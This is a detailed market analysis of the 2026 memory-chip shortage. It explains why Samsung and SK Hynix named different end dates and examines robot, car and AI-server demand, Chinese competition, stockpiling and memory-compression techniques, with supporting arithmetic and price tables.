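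Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, gave the example of ten million Optimus robots in response to Musk's post. It is based on a production goal, not a forecast for 2030. With 144 GB in each robot, the total would double to 1.44 exabytes, still less than 3% of current output. Tesla aims to deliver the first Optimus robots to customers around the end of 2027, according to 快科技. Musk has also discussed a capacity of 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California.

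Cars could matter sooner because carmakers already build roughly 90 million a year. If 14% of those, about 12.5 million, were Level 4 cars with 200 GB each, they would use 5% of current DRAM output. But today's Level 4 cars are mostly robotaxis, whose fleets are tiny compared with the car market. Cheaper driver-assistance systems are spreading faster. If every new car had 20 GB, carmakers would need 1.8 exabytes a year, as much as for 9 million Level 4 cars. Some of that demand already exists, since many cars already have driver-assistance systems.

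### How the shortage affects robot makers

Robot makers already have to compete for scarce memory. Musk announced on 1 October that Tesla would cut the LPDDR6 on its AI6 chip from 216 GB to 144 GB, to secure enough memory for Optimus production and lower the cost. If each robot has one chip, the same amount of memory can equip 50% more robots.

At Counterpoint's average DRAM price, using 144 GB instead of 216 GB would save about $1,090 per robot, reducing the memory cost from about $3,280 to $2,190, though LPDDR6 may cost more or less than the average. The saving is large compared with the price of a phone but small for a robot that sells for $20,000 or more, so securing supply may matter more to Tesla than saving this money.

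Tesla also changed the amount of memory in AI5, the chip it is developing before AI6. Musk first said Tesla would halve it from 144 GB to 72 GB, but raised the figure to 96 GB the next day. According to 박, Tesla would have been practically the only customer for the 72 GB configuration. Memory makers prefer to produce parts they can sell to several customers, so a robot maker can't always choose the exact amount of memory its models need.

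Musk expects the cut to AI6's memory capacity to have little effect on performance because bandwidth limits a robot more than capacity does, and Tesla kept the planned bandwidth. This fits the calculation for Jetson Thor, where a model that used all the memory would run too slowly to control quick movements. But Tesla can't confirm Musk's expectation until it tests production chips in finished robots. Less memory could still limit the number of models a robot can keep ready or the size of its planning model.

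Tesla is competing with AI servers for low-power memory. 박 reports that SK Hynix is mass-producing a 192 GB low-power memory module for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. One module holds a third more memory than Tesla now plans for each AI6 chip.

Robot makers are now asking for long-term contracts too. According to Fortune, the contracts that car suppliers signed with Micron by June have price ceilings close to the market prices of the second quarter of 2026, so those suppliers have some protection from later price rises. Tesla's changes to planned products are the clearest documented effect of the shortage so far, but they do not show that it has delayed robots already in production.

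### Could robots matter before 2030?

Makers of humanoid robots would have to increase production more than fivefold every year from 2026 for humanoids alone to use 5% of DRAM output in 2030. Counterpoint's figures imply growth of about 78% a year, which would leave humanoids with a negligible share of that output.

The fall in phone sales could also free more low-power memory than robots need. IDC expects phone makers to ship about 137 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2026. At 8 GB of DRAM each, those phones would have used 1.1 exabytes, enough for 8.6 million robots with 128 GB each. Much of that memory will go to AI servers instead, but robot demand is still small next to changes in existing markets.

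Robots would not add much to demand for storage either. If makers built 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 and put 4 TB of NAND flash in each, the robots would need 4.8 exabytes in total. That is the capacity of about 19,000 of the 256 TB drives that Samsung plans to sell to data centers.

Cars are more likely than humanoid robots to add noticeable demand before 2030. If carmakers fitted 20 GB driver-assistance systems to 30 million more cars a year, they would need another 0.6 exabytes of DRAM a year. That is two and a half times what 1.2 million humanoids would use with 200 GB each, but only about 0.6% of the DRAM that makers might produce in 2030.

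Robots matter more for decisions about fabs that will operate in the 2030s and 2040s. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects 930 million humanoids by 2050, according to TechSpot. If that is the number in use, and each lasts ten years, manufacturers would have to build 93 million a year just to replace old ones. At 128 GB each, the replacements would need about 12 exabytes of DRAM a year, almost a quarter of current output. Because fabs take so long to build, memory makers have to consider such forecasts well before robots use much memory.

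## Why the two companies gave different dates

SK Hynix forecast a shortage through 2030, and Samsung forecast tight supply in 2028. Both can be right, because Samsung did not say when the shortage would end. The dates probably differ because Samsung was explaining why higher spending in 2027 would add little output in 2028, while SK Hynix was describing the growth of data centers up to 2030.

### The question behind Samsung's answer

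Samsung gave its 2028 forecast while answering questions on its October call. In their prepared remarks, chief financial officer Soon-Cheol Park and Jaejune Kim of the memory business looked no further ahead than 2027, according to 黄's transcript. SK Hynix gave 2030 as the date in its press release, and its chief financial officer, Woo Hyun Kim, repeated it in his prepared remarks.

권 quotes Samsung's answer but not the analyst's question. *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망* (이, 2026) presents the answer as a response to fears that the AI chip boom had already peaked. But Samsung said it expected capital spending to rise sharply in 2027, and then explained why this would not produce many more bits in 2028, so the analyst had probably asked a narrower question about whether the new investment would end the shortage that year.

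If so, the analyst, not Samsung, chose the year 2028. This is an inference, but it would explain why Samsung said that supply would be tight in 2028 "as well" but did not mention later years.

Samsung attributed its October forecast to market research firms, but Jaejune Kim had presented a similar view as the company's own in July. Samsung may therefore have been cautious in one answer rather than without an opinion.

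### How far each argument reaches

Samsung's main argument links spending in 2027 to output in 2028. In July, Jaejune Kim made the same argument over a longer period. According to 董, he said a new fab takes more than three years to start production, so a significant increase in supply was unlikely before 2028.

That reasoning doesn't rule out a large increase in 2029. Fabs that makers began in 2025 or early 2026 could be adding output by then, including Samsung's P5, which it planned to open in 2028. Samsung's other argument, that HBM4E and HBM5 will use more wafer capacity per bit, could also apply in 2029, though Samsung used it only to explain 2028.

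SK Hynix based its forecast on demand. Woo Hyun Kim cited growth of about 40% a year until 2030 in the market for AI data-center infrastructure, and then said supply would fall short until 2030. According to 董, he expected strong growth even if some customers adjusted their investment plans.

SK Hynix's forecast shortage and the growth figures behind it both end in 2030. This could be a coincidence, or 2030 may be as far ahead as the company has looked, rather than the year it expects supply to catch up. SK Hynix gave no reason to expect a balanced market in 2031.

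C.J. Muse, an analyst at the brokerage Cantor, also linked the date to demand. MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026) quotes Muse saying that SK Hynix's outlook for AI infrastructure spending supported a "structural memory supply/demand imbalance" through 2030. Muse was commenting only on SK Hynix and did not try to explain why Samsung's date was earlier.

Each company's reasoning is on record. The claim that this reasoning led to the different dates is an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than the other explanations.

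### Contracts and products

Based on the companies' long-term contracts, one would expect the opposite result. Samsung has a contract coverage target for 2030, while SK Hynix has disclosed signed coverage only for 2027 and 2028. If contracts had determined the dates, Samsung would have had at least as much reason as SK Hynix to forecast a shortage in 2030.

SK Hynix may be more confident about the later years because it considers its DRAM and HBM sold out up to 2029, but its forecast extends to 2030.

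Having different customers is also a weak explanation for the different dates. Both companies have signed contracts with large cloud companies, so some of their information about future demand probably comes from the same buyers. A customer may have shown SK Hynix plans for 2030 that Samsung has not seen, but neither company has said so.

The two companies also sell a similar mix of products. *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) puts SK Hynix's second-quarter HBM revenue at 9.4 trillion won, or 16% of its 58.3 trillion won in DRAM revenue. Third-quarter estimates of HBM's share of DRAM revenue at the two companies were only about two percentage points apart. NAND flash brought in 26% of SK Hynix's revenue in the second quarter and roughly 30% of Samsung's memory revenue in the third.

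A maker with slightly less HBM benefits at least as much from a shortage. Samsung said on its first-quarter earnings call that conventional DRAM was earning higher margins than HBM and that the gap would narrow in 2027, according to a May note by S&P Global (2026). Both companies were also forecasting industry-wide supply, which doesn't depend on what either of them sells.

The bigger difference between Samsung and SK Hynix is Samsung's other businesses. A long shortage hurts its phone business, but chips earn almost all of the group's profit, and the phone business would gain little from a cautious forecast.

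### Habits in guidance

Samsung may be less willing to forecast several years ahead. In October 2025, Samsung (2025) set out its memory plans for 2026, which included mass production of HBM4 and more capacity for its 1c process. SK Hynix also looked ahead to 2026 for most products. It expected DRAM demand to grow by more than 20% that year and NAND demand by a high-teens percentage, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 3Q Profit* (2025). But for HBM, it forecast a shortage until 2027.

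SK Hynix gave the later date in both 2025 and 2026. It may habitually forecast later dates than Samsung, but two years are not much evidence. SK Hynix was also the leading HBM supplier in 2025, so it had more information about that market than Samsung did.

### What each company has to gain

Both companies benefit if others expect a long shortage. A customer who fears that memory will be scarce until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract with a price floor. A shareholder who expects the same has less reason to sell.

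SK Hynix had a clear reason to reassure investors. Its shares fell after its July results. Ansari and Kyal attribute the fall to revenue slightly below expectations and to fears that higher capital spending would lead to oversupply. Chief executive Kwak Noh-jung gave the 2030 date in August. On the October call, SK Hynix's managers said they considered its shares undervalued. The shares rose 11% that day.

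Samsung's investors had similar doubts. According to 董, Samsung's shares rose more than 8% after it published its July results, but lost almost all of that gain during the call on which the company forecast a shortage into 2028. Kyal (2026) attributes the weak reaction to doubts about whether the high margins on AI memory would last.

The doubts continued in October. Samsung's shares fell 2.4% on 8 October, when the company estimated a record third-quarter profit. Lee (2026) reports in *Record profits fail to impress Samsung investors* that foreign investors had sold more Samsung shares than they bought for eight trading days in a row, and that analysts disagreed about how long the memory boom would last. 鲍 (2026) reports in *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期* that the full results three weeks later included a net profit of 75.2 trillion won, 16% below market expectations.

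Samsung was also negotiating contracts with ten more customers at the time. It had as much to gain from saying "2030" as SK Hynix did, but it gave a different date. Self-interest may help explain why both companies predict a long shortage, but it doesn't explain well why their dates differ. There is no direct evidence that either company chose its date to influence customers or investors.

One maker's forecast can also raise other makers' share prices. Samsung's shares rose 9% and Micron's 4% on the day SK Hynix reported its results, according to MarketWatch. South Korea's main share index also rose more than 6% that day, so some of Samsung's gain may have had other causes.

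### How easily an end date moves

Small changes in how fast demand grows can move the end of a shortage by years. Suppose that customers want twice as much memory as makers can supply, and that supply grows by 25% a year. If demand stays flat, the ratio of demand to supply falls from 2 to 1.6 after one year, 1.28 after two and 1.02 after three, and the shortage ends soon afterwards.

In general, the number of years until the gap closes is

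ln(demand ÷ supply) ÷ ln((1 + supply growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and "demand ÷ supply" is the ratio at the start. With flat demand, this gives

ln(2) ÷ ln(1.25) = 3.1 years.

If demand grows by 10% a year, the gap takes 5.4 years to close. Counting from late October 2026, the shortage would end in late 2029 in the first case and early 2032 in the second. If demand grows as fast as supply, by 25% a year, it stays at twice the supply and the shortage never ends.

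The table gives the number of years for three starting gaps, with supply growing by 25% a year in each case.

| Demand at the start | Demand flat | Demand grows 10% a year | Demand grows 20% a year | Demand grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times supply | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | Never |
| 1.5 times supply | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.9 | Never |
| 2 times supply | 3.1 | 5.4 | 17.0 | Never |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The ratio of two comes from HBM requests to SK Hynix alone, and customers may have inflated those requests. The 25% is close to SK Hynix's forecast for the whole DRAM market in 2027, and nobody knows whether supply will keep growing at that rate.

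The gap for all DRAM is probably smaller than the gap for HBM, but a small gap doesn't make the end date easier to predict. Suppose that demand for DRAM is 20% above supply at the end of 2026. The gap would close by the end of 2028 if demand grew by about 14% a year, and by the end of 2030 if it grew by about 19% a year. So a difference of only about five percentage points in annual demand growth would move the end date from 2028 to 2030, the two years that the companies named.

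Cloud companies' spending plans are far too imprecise to distinguish between those two rates. In October, TrendForce revised its growth forecast for 2027 by ten percentage points, twice the difference between the rates. A company that names one year as the end of the shortage is therefore implying more precision than its data can support, unless it means the earliest year the shortage could end.

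By the same arithmetic, Samsung's 2028 forecast adds little to its 2027 forecast. Samsung expects the gap to widen in 2027. If demand was 25% above supply at the end of that year and supply then grew by 25% in 2028, demand would have to stop growing for the gap to close by the end of 2028. If Samsung is right about 2027, supply should therefore be tight for at least part of 2028, unless demand drops or supply grows much faster than the makers predict.

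The formula leaves out prices. When memory becomes more expensive, some customers buy less of it, as phone makers already do, which can narrow the gap without any new fabs. The formula also treats supply as growing smoothly, but output rises in steps as fabs open. A shortage could ease for a few quarters after several fabs start up, and then return.

### Other forecasts, and how the dates moved

Most recent forecasts agree that memory will be scarce in 2027 and at least part of 2028, but they start to differ about 2029. The table lists them in order, along with the two companies' earlier forecasts.

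| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | SK Hynix | HBM in short supply until 2027; growth in demand for other memory in 2026 |
| October 2025 | Samsung | Plans and rising HBM4 demand for 2026 |
| July 2026 | Morningstar | DRAM prices strong into 2028; downturn in 2029 |
| July 2026 | Samsung | Worse shortage in 2027 than in 2026, continuing into 2028 |
| August 2026 | SK Hynix | Shortage through the end of 2030 |
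| September 2026 | Micron | Supply short in 2027 and 2028 |
| October 2026 | SK Hynix | Demand exceeds supply through 2030 |
| October 2026 | C.J. Muse, Cantor | Imbalance through 2030 |
| October 2026 | Samsung | Wider gap in 2027; supply still tight in 2028 |

SK Hynix's date moved the most. In ten months, the company went from forecasting a shortage of HBM until 2027 to forecasting a shortage of all memory through 2030. The later forecast therefore covers more products as well as a longer period.

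SK Hynix's expectations for supply hardly changed between October 2025 and July 2026. Its forecast for growth in DRAM demand in 2026 rose from more than 20% to the mid-20s, according to Ansari and Kyal. Its NAND forecast stayed in the high teens. These forecasts count only the demand that makers can meet, so the later date seems to come mainly from growth in the orders they have to turn away.

Samsung also forecast further ahead in July 2026 than it had in 2025, but its forecast changed little by October. The October forecast is firmer about 2027 than the July one, because Samsung included it in its written results.

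Investors also had to adjust their expectations. After the July call, the investment newsletter aaig wrote in *Samsung earnings call* that most of Wall Street had expected the shortage to peak in 2026. Aaig had already invested on the assumption that 2027 would be the scarcest year, so it had reason to welcome Samsung's forecast.

Micron's forecast is close to Samsung's. It also covers 2027 and 2028 and gives no end date, although Micron expects supply to improve gradually in 2028. TrendForce's published forecasts go only to 2027, when it expects shortages of both HBM and DRAM as a whole.

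Morningstar and Muse disagree most clearly, mainly about supply. Morningstar expects a downturn in 2029 because makers will add a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. Muse expects makers to add less because they now have to wait one to two years for equipment. It also expects the AI boom to last longer than earlier booms. Samsung's forecast for 2028 is compatible with either view of 2029. But its claim that spending in 2027 will add little output in 2028 is hard to reconcile with the sharp increase in capacity that Morningstar expects, unless most of that increase comes from earlier spending.

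Morningstar made its forecast in July, before SK Hynix gave 2030 as its date and before Samsung doubled its number of signed contracts. Morningstar estimated that the average contract would last three years, whereas both companies now say five years is usual. Longer contracts could delay the effect of a downturn on the makers' revenue, but they would not prevent a surplus of memory.

Share prices offer another rough guide to what investors expect. In late October, SK Hynix's market value was only 3.1 times its projected 2027 earnings, according to figures from the data provider FactSet that MarketWatch cites. If the company earned the same amount every year from 2027 to 2030, its total profit over those four years would be

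4 ÷ 3.1 = 1.29 times

its market value. Investors who were confident of that outcome would normally pay much more for the shares. The low price can't be converted into an end date, because it also reflects the cost of new fabs and the risk that the projection for 2027 is wrong. But it suggests that many investors expect SK Hynix's profits to fall well before the end of 2030.

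## What could end the shortage sooner

The shortage would end before 2030 if customers bought less memory than the makers expect, or if the makers produced more. It may end sooner for NAND flash than for DRAM. In late November 2026, TrendForce forecast a surplus of NAND flash in 2027 but expected DRAM supply to stay tight all year, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). A NAND surplus in 2027 would conflict with SK Hynix's forecast, which covered all memory.

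### How a boom turns into a glut

High prices encourage makers to build fabs, but a new fab takes about three years to add much output. The makers all see the same prices, so they tend to build at the same time, and their new chips reach the market together. If demand has slowed by then, prices fall.

Makers are also slow to cut production. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make, with $6 going to the building, machines and staff and $4 to materials and power. Stopping production saves only the $4. If the price falls to $6, the maker loses $4 on each chip it sells but would lose $6 for each chip it didn't make, so it keeps the fab running and the surplus lasts. Buyers add to the surplus by using up their stocks while they wait for prices to fall further.

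Memory makers have far more money to add capacity this time. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecast that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous decade combined. But it reported growing expectations that margins will settle above the averages of earlier cycles.

The last two booms ended badly for the makers. The prices in the table are contract prices for a standard 8-gigabit PC memory chip.

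| | Boom that peaked in 2018 | Boom that peaked in 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (third quarter of 2021) |
| Lowest price afterwards | $2.81 (December 2019) | $1.30 (September 2023) |
| Fall | 66% | 68% |
| SK Hynix operating profit, trillion won | 20.8 (2018) to 2.7 (2019) | 12.4 (2021) to a loss of 7.7 (2023) |
| Samsung chip division, trillion won | 44.6 (2018) to 14.0 (2019) | 29.2 (2021) to a loss of 14.9 (2023) |

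By 2018, cloud companies had bought more server memory than they needed. In 2022, people who had bought PCs and phones during the pandemic stopped replacing them, and manufacturers had too many parts in stock.

Memory makers were optimistic shortly before both downturns. In July 2018, SK Hynix expected favorable conditions to continue in the second half of the year, but contract prices started falling in October. In December 2021, Micron forecast that DRAM demand would grow by a mid-to-high-teens percentage in 2022. By September 2022, it had cut that forecast to the low to mid single digits. Both companies misjudged what customers would buy within the next year, which should have been much easier to predict than demand in 2030.

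### A cut in cloud spending

Chinese cloud providers have already cut planned purchases of server DRAM outside their long-term agreements, but North American providers took up much of the supply this freed, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). The Chinese providers also cut their orders for enterprise SSDs, and extra North American orders did not make up for those cuts. The brokerage GF Securities lowered its 2027 DRAM price forecast after the Chinese cuts, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026).

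TrendForce gave three reasons for the slowdown in DRAM buying, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Changes in American policy could delay data centers, Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies, and international tensions were affecting where advanced chips can go. Buyers were therefore reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, though TrendForce said the effect on demand was still unclear.

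OpenAI's revenue is another concern. At the end of November it was running at $50 billion a year, about 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 윤 (2026), *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'*. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said investors would worry more about demand for processors and memory if the slowdown reduced investment in data centers.

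A fairly small cut could be enough to end the DRAM shortage. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects DRAM supply to fall short by only 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. By the earlier estimate, nine large cloud companies account for about half of all memory spending. If they also bought half of the DRAM, a 10% cut in their purchases would reduce total demand by

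0.10 × 0.50 = 5%,

roughly the whole gap in 2027. In 2028, a cut of between 2% and 3% would do. The cuts would have to be somewhat larger if the companies' share of bits is smaller than their share of spending, as it probably is.

SK Hynix says it no longer depends on a few investors in AI infrastructure. On its October call, chief financial officer Woo Hyun Kim said this investment was spreading from a small group of early buyers to a wider range of companies and governments, 董 reports.

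The Chinese order cuts only partly support this. Other buyers took most of the DRAM, as one would expect during a shortage, but they were also large cloud companies. Ordinary businesses and governments have yet to show that they could replace a big American customer, and losing one would leave a much larger gap than the Chinese cuts did.

### Customers who order too much

Customers may be buying memory to store it rather than use it. Suppose a company uses 10 units a week, or 130 in a quarter, and normally keeps four weeks' supply in stock. Worried about the shortage, it decides to keep ten weeks' supply instead. It now has to buy an extra 60 units:

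130 + 60 = 190.

When it later feels safe and returns to four weeks' stock, it needs only 130 − 60 = 70 units that quarter. Its orders have fallen by 63%, although its memory use has not changed. A maker that mistook the 190 units for real demand and built a fab to meet it would have too much capacity.

Shortages encourage buyers to stockpile. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. This probably describes what is left for smaller buyers after the makers have served their largest customers. It can't describe total output, since both South Korean makers expect to ship more DRAM in the fourth quarter. The smaller buyers therefore have good reason to stock up when they can.

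권 and 박 report that SK Hynix responds to doubts about its orders by pointing to the deposits in its long-term contracts. A deposit discourages a customer from asking three makers for the same memory and then buying from only one, but it doesn't stop a customer from taking delivery of memory and stockpiling it. Deposits also cover only the part of SK Hynix's output that is under contract.

TrendForce's main forecast is that conventional DRAM prices will first fall in early 2028. In its weaker scenario, server purchases slow more sharply, buyers start running down their stocks, and prices fall in the last quarter of 2027, GeekRadar reports.

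### Too many new fabs

By December 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix had told investment banks that they were still wary of aggressive expansion, according to the Korean newspaper Hankyung, cited in TrendForce News' *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025).

SK Hynix now intends to finish all four fabs at Yongin by 2033 instead of 2045, as 张 (2026) reports in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*. It will spend 35.2 trillion won on the second fab and another 19.1 trillion on M17 in Cheongju. Samsung has started building an HBM plant at Onyang about a year early and plans to open it in June 2028.

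SK Hynix says it can avoid a glut by building in phases. It will put up the shells of new fabs early, open the clean rooms one at a time, and install machines as demand appears. Machines make up most of the cost of a modern fab, so an unused shell wastes relatively little money. If demand holds up, a finished shell can cut the wait for full output from about three years to just over one, as at M15X.

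Phased building is a sensible way for a company to limit its own risk, but it doesn't prevent the whole industry from expanding at once. Suppose three makers of equal size supply the market, and each has an empty shell that could raise its output by 15%. If one maker fills its shell with machines, total supply rises by 5%, about enough to close the gap Goldman expects in 2027, but if all three do, supply rises by 15% and the shortage becomes a large surplus. Each maker would see the same shortage and have the same reason to buy machines. Because the shells are already built, the surplus could also arrive sooner than in earlier cycles.

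SK Hynix also argues that supply grows by less than the number of fabs. This may make a surplus smaller, but analysts disagree about whether it will prevent one. Morgan Stanley warned on 9 November that fabs opening from late 2027 could reduce profits from 2028, according to 김. Micron's managers expect both 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026. Goldman agrees about 2027, which it says may be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years, but not about 2028.

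### Chinese memory makers

Goldman expects a smaller gap in 2028 mainly because of new supply, mostly from China. It expects the bit output of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, to grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, 张 reports. Micron expects the whole industry's output to grow by only a little over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028.

Outside estimates put CXMT's capacity at roughly 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. At that time, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that CXMT's expansion would slow until new buildings were ready, but that its output would still grow much faster than the industry average. CXMT's revenue passed 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. That was around 8% of total DRAM sales of about $192 billion.

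This gives a rough idea of what CXMT could change. If its share of bits is also 8% and it grows as Goldman expects while the industry grows by 22%, it will have about 9% of the market in 2027. In 2028 it would then grow ten percentage points faster than the industry, which adds

0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9%

to world supply. That is small, but Goldman expects a gap of only 1.2% that year. If CXMT grew no faster than everyone else, the gap would be about 2%. Its share of bits may be higher than 8%, because it sells little of the most expensive memory, and the effect would then be larger.

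Export controls limit what CXMT can make. American rules have restricted sales of equipment for advanced DRAM to China since October 2022, and ASML can't sell its EUV machines there. CXMT therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes more steps per wafer. It has still developed DDR5 and LPDDR5X, which PCs, phones and many servers use. It is also pursuing the upright 4F² cell, which fits more bits into an area without needing smaller features. Micron says it has studied that design for 20 years and sees no practical way to keep shrinking it.

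CXMT is further behind in HBM. Goldman expects it to start supplying HBM2E and HBM3 in 2027, when its rivals will be moving to HBM4E, and to reach 6% of the HBM market in 2028. But its conventional memory could help AI data centers indirectly, because if Chinese phone makers buy more from CXMT, Samsung and SK Hynix can use more of their wafers for servers.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) could have a similar effect on NAND flash. It could process more than 130,000 wafers a month in 2025 and planned to open a third fab in Wuhan in 2027. The American rules restrict equipment for making NAND with 128 or more layers, and the United States has blocked most American sales to YMTC since December 2022. YMTC has still made NAND with well over 200 layers, partly by making the memory cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and bonding them together. NAND doesn't need EUV machines, so the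 ban on selling those to China matters less to YMTC than to CXMT.

### Models that need less memory

Researchers have found several ways to shrink the KV cache. The table applies some of their results to the earlier example, the 33 GB cache for a 100,000-token text in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Reported result | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 bits per number | 33 GB |
| KVzip (2025), which drops less useful entries | 3 to 4 times smaller | 8 to 11 GB |
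| TurboQuant (Google, 2025), which rounds each number | No loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number | 7.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, which stores compressed keys and values (2025 figures) | About 70 KB per token, against 328 KB | 7.0 GB |

DeepSeek reported a larger reduction in April 2026, saying its V4-Pro model needs about a tenth as much cache as its earlier V3.2 model for a text of a million tokens. Google's results worried investors, and shares in memory makers fell in March 2026 after Google publicized TurboQuant.

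These savings don't reduce a data center's memory needs by the same proportion. If half of a server's memory holds caches and the other half holds weights, TurboQuant would reduce the total to

0.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 ÷ 16 = 61%

of what it was. Usage would then have to grow by 64% to bring demand back to its old level (1 ÷ 0.61). Some operators already use compressed models, so they have less left to save.

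Growth of 64% is plausible because smaller caches make AI cheaper to run. The eight Rubin GPUs in the earlier example could hold about 300 of these conversations instead of 66, so the operator could charge less for each one or allow longer texts. MarketWatch reports that SK Hynix describes a similar "virtuous cycle" for AI in general, in which productivity gains and new revenue lead to more use and more investment.

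So far, demand has grown faster than the savings. DeepSeek first published its compressed design in 2024, and memory became much scarcer over the next two years. This is only weak evidence that compression increases total demand, since the shortage might have been worse without it. But during a shortage, an operator can use the memory it saves to serve customers who are already waiting. Compression is a greater risk to memory makers once that backlog is gone. Goldman lists more efficient use of memory, along with data-center delays, among the main risks to its forecast.

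### Memory prices by December 2026

Consumer memory prices weakened first. In late October, small sellers in China were cutting SSD prices and retail DDR4 and DDR5 prices were falling, while contract prices for server memory held firm, according to *三星电子三季度业绩低于预期，股价一度跌超6%* (王, 2026).

DRAM contract prices were still rising in the fourth quarter, but more slowly. The table gives TrendForce's forecasts of quarterly price changes. The DRAM forecasts are from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and the NAND forecasts are from 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

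| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10% to +15% | – |
| Q1 2027 | +5% to +10% | 0% to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3% to +8% | Falling |
| Q3 2027 | 0% to +5% | Falling |
| Q4 2027 | 0% to +5% | Falling |

A week after publishing the DRAM figures on 18 November, TrendForce cut its revenue forecasts for 2027 and said DRAM prices might stay flat in the second half of that year. It now expects NAND makers to increase supply by 25% to 30% in 2027, far more than the high-teens growth SK Hynix forecast.

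The end of the shortage would not make memory cheap straight away. Goldman expects the average price of conventional DRAM to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028. The 2028 price would then be

1.32 × 0.81 = 1.07

times the 2026 average. For NAND, Goldman's forecasts of a 20% rise and a 21% fall would leave the price about 5% lower than in 2026.

### How investors judged the forecasts

Investors welcomed SK Hynix's results, and its shares closed up almost 11% on 28 October. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2% the next day. 金融界's *三星单季利润暴增近九倍仍遭抛售，AI芯片盛宴为何未能打动市场？* (2026) attributes the fall to chip profits slightly below expectations, a lack of new detail on shareholder returns, and doubts about how long AI investment would last. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, blamed the shareholder returns, according to Dow Jones' *Samsung Shares Fall as Shareholder-Return Plans Disappoint*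 (2026). The fall is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought of Samsung's shortage forecast.

SK Hynix also cited market conditions when its subsidiary Solidigm dropped its share sale and listing plans. A company that makes storage drives for AI data centers would normally find it easy to raise money during a shortage.

Shares fell further in November, as Morgan Stanley cut its target price for SK Hynix by 38% and for Samsung by 19%. Goldman cut its targets by 43% and 30%, but still recommended buying both. Shawn Kim, who wrote the Morgan Stanley report, warned of a memory downturn in August 2021, before prices collapsed, but he gave a similar warning in September 2024, shortly before SK Hynix's profits reached new records.

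The table gives closing prices in won. The October price is from *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed* (Nam, 2026), and the 1 December prices are from *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026).

| Date | Samsung | SK Hynix | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | 232,000 | – | Samsung's results |
| 23 November | 177,500 | 1,085,000 | Goldman's lower targets |
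| 1 December | 193,200 | 1,260,000 | Record South Korean exports in November, driven by chips |
| 4 December | 188,800 | 1,253,000 | Report on OpenAI's revenue |

The November prices were the lowest since the spring. Shares then recovered, and on the morning of 4 December they rose again after Goldman upgraded Micron and called fears of a memory slowdown excessive, as 윤 (2026) reports in *코스피, 장 초반 '5600선' 회복⋯반도체株 상승 '순항'*. By the close, the news about OpenAI had turned those gains into losses of about 6% at both companies. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) also links the wider market's fall to OpenAI. (윤 prints Samsung's closing price as 188,000 won, but the reported fall of 12,200 won gives 188,800.)

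Goldman concluded in November that the shares already reflected no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below its own forecast. It also estimated that if prices fell as far as in recent severe downturns, Samsung's operating profit in 2028 would be 54% below the bank's main forecast, but its operating margin would still be 35%. In the last downturn, Samsung's chip division lost money in every quarter of 2023.
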